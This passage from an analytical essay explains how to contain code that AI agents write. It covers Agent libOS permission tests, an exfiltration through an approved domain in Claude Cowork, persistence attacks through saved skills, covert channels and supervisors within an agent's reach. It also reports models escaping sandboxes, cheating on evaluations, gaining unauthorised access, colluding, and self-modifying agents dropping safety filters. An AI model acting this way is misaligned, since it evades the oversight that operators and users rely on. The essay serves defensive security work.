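Agent libOS resolves the path to the actual file, so that it treats indirect and direct paths the same. It then checks the six conditions. If the operation needs a person's approval, the process waits while other processes continue. Once all six conditions hold, it records what it is about to do, writes the file and records the outcome.

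If a bug had produced a path in the payments folder, the tool would still have passed its registration checks unless its tests covered that case. The system would refuse the write because the process has no capability for that folder. But if the tool saved €1.25 as the amount of a €1,250 invoice, all six conditions would hold and the wrong amount would go into the archive.

### Child processes

An agent could get around limits on its authority if it could create a helper with more authority than its own. In Agent libOS, a process can pass on a permission unchanged or narrow it, but it can't widen it. The invoice agent might start a child process to sort scans and let it read only the scans folder. A tool that the child writes can then read only that folder, even though the parent is allowed to write to the archive.

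A child process's resource use also counts against its parent's budget, so an agent can't escape a limit by dividing work among child processes. A process can gain authority over data objects it creates, but this gives it no access to anything that existed before.

Likewise, a process started from a checkpoint gets a saved permission only if the original process still has it, so a permission withdrawn since the checkpoint is not restored.

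### How well the rule worked in tests

Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks in which a fixed script, not a model, chose the actions. In an earlier 27-task version of the test, the scripts tried to read secrets, delete protected files and gain authority through new tools or child processes. The table compares the full system with simpler arrangements and with versions that each lack one protection.

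| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks passed for safety | Unauthorised effects among those carried out | Permitted effects wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Tool wrappers only | 30 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tool wrappers that ask for confirmation | 31 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Simulated sandbox only | 24 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
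| Full system without the approval step | 32 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Full system without separate memory for each process | 33 of 33 | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Full system without reduced authority for child processes | 33 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The simulated sandbox refused 15 permitted effects and let 20 unauthorised ones through, which fits the argument that where code runs and what it may do are separate questions. But the sandbox and the two wrapper arrangements were simple stand-ins written for the test. Zhang presents their results as the consequences of leaving out particular checks, and the results don't show how secure real sandboxes or other agent frameworks are.

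The versions with one protection removed are more informative. Letting child processes keep too much authority led to one unauthorised effect, so the rule limiting their authority made a difference in the test. Removing the approval step led to no unauthorised effects, either because the other conditions were sufficient or because the tasks contained nothing that only a person would have stopped.

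Zhang also reports 42 runs in which a real model chose the actions. Twelve of these were longer jobs, with three runs each of software maintenance, research, data analysis and work in a customer portal. In the portal, the model had to make one partial refund and ignore an instruction planted in the customer data. All 12 runs passed for both safety and usefulness.

The other 30 runs compared two ways of presenting tools to the model. In 15 runs it received a short list that it could expand, and in the other 15, the full list from the start. The model had the same authority in both groups. It reached the right result in all 30 runs, and 13 of the 15 runs in each group were correct in every respect, including the route taken and a proper finish. The short list reduced the average input from about 104,000 tokens to 71,000, although the model needed more calls. These runs support separating visible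 tools from authority, but they provide little evidence about attacks.

The real-model runs are also weak evidence about generated code. In the data-analysis jobs the model wrote a script, but the test never ran it. The evidence that a self-written tool stays within its authority comes mainly from the scripted tasks.

Zhang cautions that the rates describe one set of tasks and, for the real-model runs, one model configuration, and that they are not estimates of the risk in ordinary use. Zhang also describes the system as an ordinary Python program that relies on the operating system beneath it, not a kernel-grade sandbox. If the operator allows a tool to start a native program, that program can act outside the checks. An attacker can still mislead the model into taking a harmful action that the model's permissions allow. Zhang makes no claim about how much the checks slow an agent down.

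### Data that left through an approved domain

A permission can be broader than it looks. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has a network filter that allows connections only to approved domains. The approved list included Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. According to Anthropic, an outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder had led Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account on the same service. The virtual machine was working as designed when its filter checked the destination, found it on the list and allowed the upload.

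A filter that checks only the domain permits every function the code can reach there. The service at that domain may offer many functions, such as reading, uploading and deleting, to millions of accounts. Anthropic used to regard its list of allowed domains as a set of safe destinations, and now regards each entry as a grant of capabilities. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (July 2026) draws the same lesson from the case.

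Buggy code can cause the same kind of failure without an attacker. If the operator approves the bank's domain so that a tool can read the account balance, the filter will also allow payment requests to that domain. Whether a mistaken request moves money then depends on the tool's credentials and the bank's checks.

Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. Cowork's virtual machine limited which files the code could read, but the code could still release them through the approved domain. The case also resembles Hardy's, because Claude used the user's authority to read the files and the attacker's to store them. The filter could not distinguish between the two.

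Anthropic fixed this by adding a filter inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the access token issued to that virtual machine, so code can no longer upload files to a stranger's account. The filter has to run inside the virtual machine because the service can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. The token lasts for one session and has fewer permissions than the user, and Anthropic can withdraw it without affecting the user's own access.

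Other designs control the function as well as the destination. In Agent libOS, a generated tool can't supply a web address or credentials. It names a service and a function that the operator has registered, and the system fills in the address and credentials. The system also labels data by sensitivity and checks whether the recipient has clearance for it. Some sensitive data also needs a person's approval for that exact transfer. These rules would probably have blocked the Cowork upload, though nobody has tested this. They would not have helped if the operator had registered the whole service as one trusted recipient and let each tool choose the account.

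Podala Narasimha's design also checks the details of a request. For example, an operator can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running but forbid it to set the number to zero. The rule applies whether the agent was misled or made an arithmetic mistake.

### What narrow authority costs

Removing a permission may stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Podala Narasimha, following Willison and Meta, advises against letting one session combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside or change things there, unless a person approves. The Cowork case involved all three, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. But an office worker may well want an agent to read a file from a customer, compare it with the company's records and send a reply, which also requires all three.

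Tymshare had the same difficulty. Hardy recalls that each new permission for a category of files made some secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 uses of "and" and "or". Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller because capabilities replaced many special rules. However, Hardy gives no figures and worked for a company that had built such a system.

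In its earlier, 27-task test, Agent libOS wrongly refused 7.0% of permitted effects. The refusals came from three attempts to use new packages or child processes, which needed permissions that nobody had granted in advance. The current version refused nothing it should have allowed, but the tasks have changed too, and Zhang warns against comparing rates between versions. A fixed script also makes no unexpected requests, whereas an agent that invents its tools as it works is likely to need permissions that its operator didn't foresee.

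A system can let an agent request permissions it lacks. Agent libOS does this, though an ordinary request can't obtain access as broad as writing to all files. Anthropic found with Claude Code that frequent requests make users less attentive. It has since added a mode in which a model decides whether to approve commands in the user's place. The model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and allows about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using this mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

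Companies may also decide that broad authority is worth the risk. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected outright a year earlier. It says its developers are more productive as a result.

Limiting an agent's authority interferes least with its work when the agent can prepare an action and leave the final step to someone else. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents propose changes for review where possible, so that a person can inspect and reverse them. The invoice agent could likewise have permission to prepare a list of payments but not to send them. An accountant would have to spend time approving each list, but might notice an error such as a payment of €1.25 to a supplier who is owed €1,250.

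## Why protection against bugs falls short against adversarial code

An accountant who checks the payment list may notice €1.25 because the amount looks odd. A thief using the same list would pick an amount that looks normal. Isolation, supervision, restarts and result checks all work reasonably well against bugs, and it is tempting to conclude that a system that contains buggy code will also contain hostile code. That conclusion depends on six assumptions:

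- Faults show themselves.
- They strike without choosing the weakest point.
- They happen independently of each other.
- A restart returns the program to a clean state.
- The supervisor is out of the code's reach.
- Permitted channels carry only the traffic their designers intended.

Bugs meet most of these conditions most of the time, but adversarial code can violate all of them. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a prompt injection, a line of text addressed to the model. The agent follows it while writing a new payment tool. The tool pays every supplier correctly except one, whose account number it replaces with the attacker's.

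### Faults that show themselves

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program. Even if the program can read only the data the customer gives it, it can do harm by returning wrong results or by passing the data to its owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

People noticed the comma function's underpayment because a supplier received too little money. If the new payment tool also sent the supplier list to a competitor, nobody would be missing anything, so the leak could go unnoticed. Logs may not reveal it either. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. A system like VIGIL, which looks for delays and failures in a log, would find neither.

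Testing a tool before use assumes that it will behave the same way afterwards. Adversarial code can check where it is running and then behave differently, and a sandbox may reveal more than its operator expects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, with some countermeasures in place. The agent still worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

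Protections that don't depend on symptoms, such as a memory cap or a blocked network connection, avoid this problem because they work the same way however healthy the code looks. Checking against an independent record also helps. If the harness compared each account number with the company's supplier list, it would catch the altered payment, provided the tool couldn't edit the list.

### Faults that strike at random

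The Nooks experiments put errors into drivers at random, so the 99% reduction in crashes is an average over random errors. Suppose a boundary blocks 999 of every 1,000 kinds of forbidden operation. A bug that attempts one of them at random has a 0.1% chance of getting through. Code that tries them all is certain to get through, and an attacker who knows which kind is not blocked needs only one attempt.

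A low failure rate per attempt is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who had 100 attempts and could adapt succeeded 5 to 6% of the time. If each of 100 independent attempts had exactly a 0.1% chance, at least one would succeed about 9.5% of the time, so repetition alone is enough to explain the increase. These figures measure a model's resistance to prompt injection, not the strength of an isolation boundary, but the same concern applies to both.

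A defence against attackers therefore has to cover every route an attacker could take. Agent libOS aims for this by checking permissions in the shared functions that new tools depend on. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that protecting only some routes into an agent lets attacks through the others.

### Failures that happen independently

Voting among versions of the invoice function helps only if their failures are mostly independent, and an attacker can make the versions fail in the same way. If a model writes all three versions after reading the same poisoned invoice, they may all contain the same false account number, and voting won't detect it because the versions agree.

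Agents that exchange messages can also pass on an attack. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a self-propagating attack spread between agents in 64.5% of 1,800 trials. Byzantine fault tolerance can handle replicas that send false information, but only if the number of faulty replicas stays below a limit. Lin and colleagues add that these methods assume a fixed pattern of faults, whereas hostile agents can adapt to the defence.

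Layers of protection also work better together when they fail independently. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks together miss 0.01% if their failures are unrelated, but 1% if the same attacks defeat both. Two language models that read the same text probably share many weaknesses. A language model and a fixed rule about account numbers probably share fewer, because the wording of an invoice doesn't affect the rule.

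### What a restart clears

If an agent keeps nothing between sessions, restarting it works against attacks much as it does against bugs. Lin and colleagues note that a prompt injection corrupts only one session of such an agent, and that a reset returns the agent to its original state.

But a saved tool can carry an attack from one sandbox to the next. In the example, the agent reads the injected text once, in the invoice. It then writes the altered payment tool, and the harness saves it. When the session ends, the harness deletes the sandbox, but the next session starts in a new sandbox and loads the tool library, including the altered tool. The attacker needs no further access, even if somebody has deleted the invoice by then. If the tool crashes, the supervisor will restart it.

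Anthropic notes that an attack can also survive in the agent's memory, project instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, all of which an agent may reload when it starts. Agents may also be poor at rejecting bad tools. Lin and colleagues cite research in which agents rejected externally flagged tools in only 7% of cases.

Lampson's first rule for confining a program is that it must be memoryless, meaning that it can't keep information from one call to the next. A tool library breaks this rule because its purpose is to keep information between calls.

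A restart can still clear the compromise if it uses an image of the whole environment saved before the attack. The new session must not reuse anything the code could write to, including the current tool library, writable shared folders and later checkpoints. The code must also have been unable to change the harness or the image. The source of the attack must be gone too, because an agent that reads the same invoice again may write the same tool again. Even then, the restart doesn't recover stolen data or money, and the operator has to replace any password the code could read.

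The restart also discards every good tool written since the image was made. To keep those tools, an operator needs to know which tools came from the affected session, and not every framework records this.

### Forty payloads in two frameworks

Lin and colleagues tested how well attacks persist in OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source assistants. They used the latest stable versions as of June 2026, with GPT-5 as the model, and ran each of 40 attack scenarios three times. Ten scenarios targeted the integrity of the agent's behaviour, ten targeted confidential system data, ten targeted availability and ten targeted users' privacy.

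Hermes can gain a skill, its name for a saved tool, in two ways. A user can install one from a hub, after a scanner checks it. A background review agent also runs every few turns, turns recent experience into skills and saves them as executable Python files, which the scanner doesn't check by default. OpenClaw queues each proposed addition and saves it only if the user approves.

| Route | Check | Payloads that persisted |
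|---|---|---|
| Hermes, background review | None | 40 of 40 |
| Hermes, installation from the hub | Scanner | 39 of 40 |
| OpenClaw | User's approval | 0 of 40 |

The scanner also flagged three other payloads in one run out of three, but they persisted anyway. Lin and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the model rewriting the attack as it creates the skill, which can make the saved code look like an ordinary utility. They blame the background route on misplaced trust, since Hermes treats a skill as safe because its own agent wrote it, even though the agent may have been following text from outside. Hermes also keeps no record of where its skills came from and has no version-controlled way to roll them back.

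The results are good evidence that a widely used framework had an unguarded route, but much weaker evidence for the paper's general claim that self-evolution makes every known category of attack lasting instead of temporary. Two frameworks and one model are a small sample, and the frameworks differ in several ways. OpenClaw stores what it learns as data instead of executable code, and it scans additions from every source. But its approval queue alone can explain all 40 blocks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the other differences matter.

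OpenClaw's perfect score is also little evidence that its users would reject a payload, because Lin and colleagues counted a payload as blocked once it was waiting for a user's approval. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests.

A saved skill can persist without doing damage, since it does nothing until something runs it. Some of the scenarios also look more like bugs than attacks. In one, a user asks for a skill that improves all the other skills, and the result keeps triggering the creation of more skills until the system becomes unresponsive. Like an attack, this fault persists because nothing checks the skill before Hermes saves it.

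The paper's figures are not always consistent. According to the abstract, the scanner blocks 2.5% of attacks on the background route, but the detailed results place that one block on the installation route. According to the conclusion, the scanner blocks five of eight payloads. The mechanism doesn't depend on these figures, because any harness that saves and reloads an agent's code without checking it can also save and reload an attack. But 40 chosen scenarios can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

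### A supervisor within reach

A bug can damage a supervisor only by chance, but adversarial code can target it. The code may be able to change the supervisor's files, the signals it receives or the text it reads.

An agent that can edit its own harness can also edit the checks in it, and may do so without hostile intent. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly changes itself and keeps whichever version scores best. A safety filter takes time and rejects some high-scoring outputs, so a version without the filter may score higher and replace the one that had it.

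The loss can also be gradual. In the paper's hypothetical example, each version complies with safety rules 1% less than the one before. After 50 versions, compliance has fallen by about 40% (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), yet any two consecutive versions look nearly the same. This is a reason to compare new versions with much older ones as well as with the previous one.

A tool can also deliberately crash often enough to exceed its OTP supervisor's restart limit, which brings down the supervisor and every other tool under it.

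A language model acting as a supervisor is more exposed to attack, because it reads text that the code or an attacker can influence. Investigating an attack can also spread it. After the February 2026 exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the harmful prompt in the company's internal chat. When somebody pointed out that some internal agents read that chat, the staff added a marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

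A supervisor is much harder to attack if it runs outside the isolation boundary, accepts only a few simple inputs and follows rules that the code it supervises can't change. Lin and colleagues compare such rules to memory protection enforced by hardware. It also helps if no component can grant exceptions. In Cowork's first design, no process outside the virtual machine could choose to run a command without protection, so an attacker couldn't get an exception by misleading the model.

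### Channels that carry something else

In the Cowork case, stolen files left through an approved domain because the filter checked only the destination. Lampson had described the more general confinement problem in 1973, which is how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any program except its caller. He divided the possible leaks into three groups.

| Channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for the payment tool |
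|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | A file in a shared folder |
| Legitimate | The bill for using the program, which its owner receives | The reference text on a payment |
| Covert, meaning never intended to carry information | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The time at which it sends each payment |

A bug is very unlikely to send a meaningful message by slowing down a computer, so fault-tolerant systems can mostly ignore covert channels. But a hostile program can use them on purpose. Lampson noted that such a program can transmit information reliably as long as it has some effect on the system's performance, however small. The transfer may be very slow.

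A program that never calls another program could not leak, but this rule is impractical because even reading a file requires calling the operating system. Lampson proposed that every program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined too. The operating system's supervisor can't be confined, so the caller must trust it. The caller must also decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, which Lampson called masking, and the supervisor must enforce this, for example by slowing the program down. If the overhead is too high, the caller can limit each channel's capacity and accept a small leak.

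For the payment tool, masking could mean that the harness writes the reference text itself from the invoice number. Suppose the tool can still choose among 16 times for each payment. Each choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so ten payments a day can carry 40 bits, or about five characters. That is enough to leak a short password within days, but a one-megabyte customer list would take more than 500 years. If the harness sent every payment at a fixed time, the timing would carry no information.

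Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For most agents, though, the open channels carry so much more than the hidden ones that they should be dealt with first. In an evaluation that AISI reported in August 2026, virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the institute had deliberately given them internet access. The agents took sustained, unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations.

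### Code that works around a restriction

Some code bypasses a restriction even though it has no bug and no hostile purpose. Suppose the invoice agent no longer has permission to write to the archive. To finish the job its user gave it, the agent writes a tool that reaches the folder through another program's access. The operator would approve of finishing the job but not of doing it this way.

Anthropic has observed Claude models escaping a sandbox to complete a task and searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company says more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

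Two later reports describe such behaviour outside a simulation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how a test was scoring them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some that worked around a restriction, and reports minimal real-world impact. When agents cooperate like those in the Hugging Face incident, a harness can't treat their failures as independent.

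Agents that work around restrictions also complicate the case for least privilege. A denied request makes a fault visible, which helps an agent that has made a mistake. But an agent that keeps trying to finish its task may respond by looking for another route, and every retry gives it another chance to find one.

Impossible tasks seem to encourage agents to look for workarounds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that agents often try other ways to complete a challenge when they can't complete it as intended. It asks outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment.

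The advice about phrasing follows several incidents in which such a claim was false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

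Training can make workarounds more likely. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later cybersecurity simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the several public Anthropic models tested in the same simulations misbehaved as much. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tests put no real system at risk, but they are less direct evidence of what would happen on real systems. Anthropic doesn't consider cheating in training the only cause of such behaviour.

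An explicit instruction may stop a model that is trying to do its job properly, but it has no effect on an attacker's finished program. An isolation boundary can stop both, as well as ordinary bugs, without anyone having to tell them apart.

### Missing credentials and well-tested components

Some protections do not depend on the six assumptions. If a password never enters the sandbox, no code in the sandbox can steal it. Anthropic points out that this holds whether the danger comes from a user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected route. However, keeping the password out of the sandbox doesn't prevent every misuse of it. A payment tool without access to the bank password may still be able to send the harness a request to pay the wrong account.

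Anthropic also reports that standard isolation components held up across its products while its own additions, such as the network filter in the Cowork case, failed. Its explanation is that established hypervisors, system-call filters and container software have survived far more attacks than anything a developer builds for one product. By that reasoning, a wrapper that an agent has just written may be the least reliable component in the system, so the isolation boundary shouldn't depend on it.

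The company's account covers only failures that somebody noticed, so it supports the claim that standard components are safe less strongly than the claim that they are safer than new ones.

### Whether the record still holds

Anthropic's later reports mostly fit the same pattern. In August 2026 it said that automated monitors had reviewed its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations that used its sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models had used configuration mistakes but had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

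Configuration was also the problem in the four cybersecurity incidents, which happened in an outside partner's environment. Claude didn't have to break an isolation component, because the connection to the internet was already open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. But such searches can miss incidents, as an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts did when it missed the group containing the fourth one.

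At least one clear exception to the pattern exists. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer, the environment's configuration. It has since moved its high-risk cyber evaluations to stronger isolation, and it gets unreleased models to try to escape so that it can find and fix weaknesses.

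Models are also becoming much better at finding weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never managed.

A component's record against human attackers is therefore a weaker guide to how it will perform against current models. Standard components are probably still better than new code, because models can search new code too, and experts have had less time to find and fix its defects. But a boundary that held against last year's models may not hold against this year's, so operators need to retest it as models improve.

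### What each protection catches and misses

The table assumes that the operator has configured each protection correctly.

| Protection | What it catches in buggy code | What it misses in adversarial code |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation boundary | Crashes, stray memory access, changes to files outside | Misuse of permitted channels, covert channels, attacks on unknown defects in the boundary |
| Time and resource limits | Hangs, memory leaks, runaway processes | Harm done within the limits |
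| Supervisor with a fixed policy | Crashes, and hangs that a timer turns into crashes | Code that never fails visibly, and deliberate crashes that use up the restart limit |
| Language model as supervisor | Loops, repeated work, drift from the task | Actions missing from its records, and text written to mislead it |
| Restart | Transient faults and damaged memory | Anything hostile that the restart reloads |
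| Repair by a model | Bugs that raise an error or fail a test | Hostile code that passes its tests |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Lost or damaged local state | Attacks from before the checkpoint, outside effects, reuse of old approvals |
| Acceptance test | Results that break a known condition | Harmful results chosen to meet the condition |
| Vote among versions | Errors that most versions don't share | The same attack in most versions |
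| Scan before use | Recognisable dangerous operations | Disguised operations, and code that arrives by an unscanned route |
| Human approval | Mistakes that an attentive person can recognise | Plausible requests, and requests that a tired person approves |
| Holding back outside effects | Errors found before release | Harmful effects that pass the final check |
| Narrow authority | Access to anything outside the permitted area | Harm that the permissions allow |
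| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Accidental disclosure of passwords and keys | Misuse of actions that the harness performs with those credentials |
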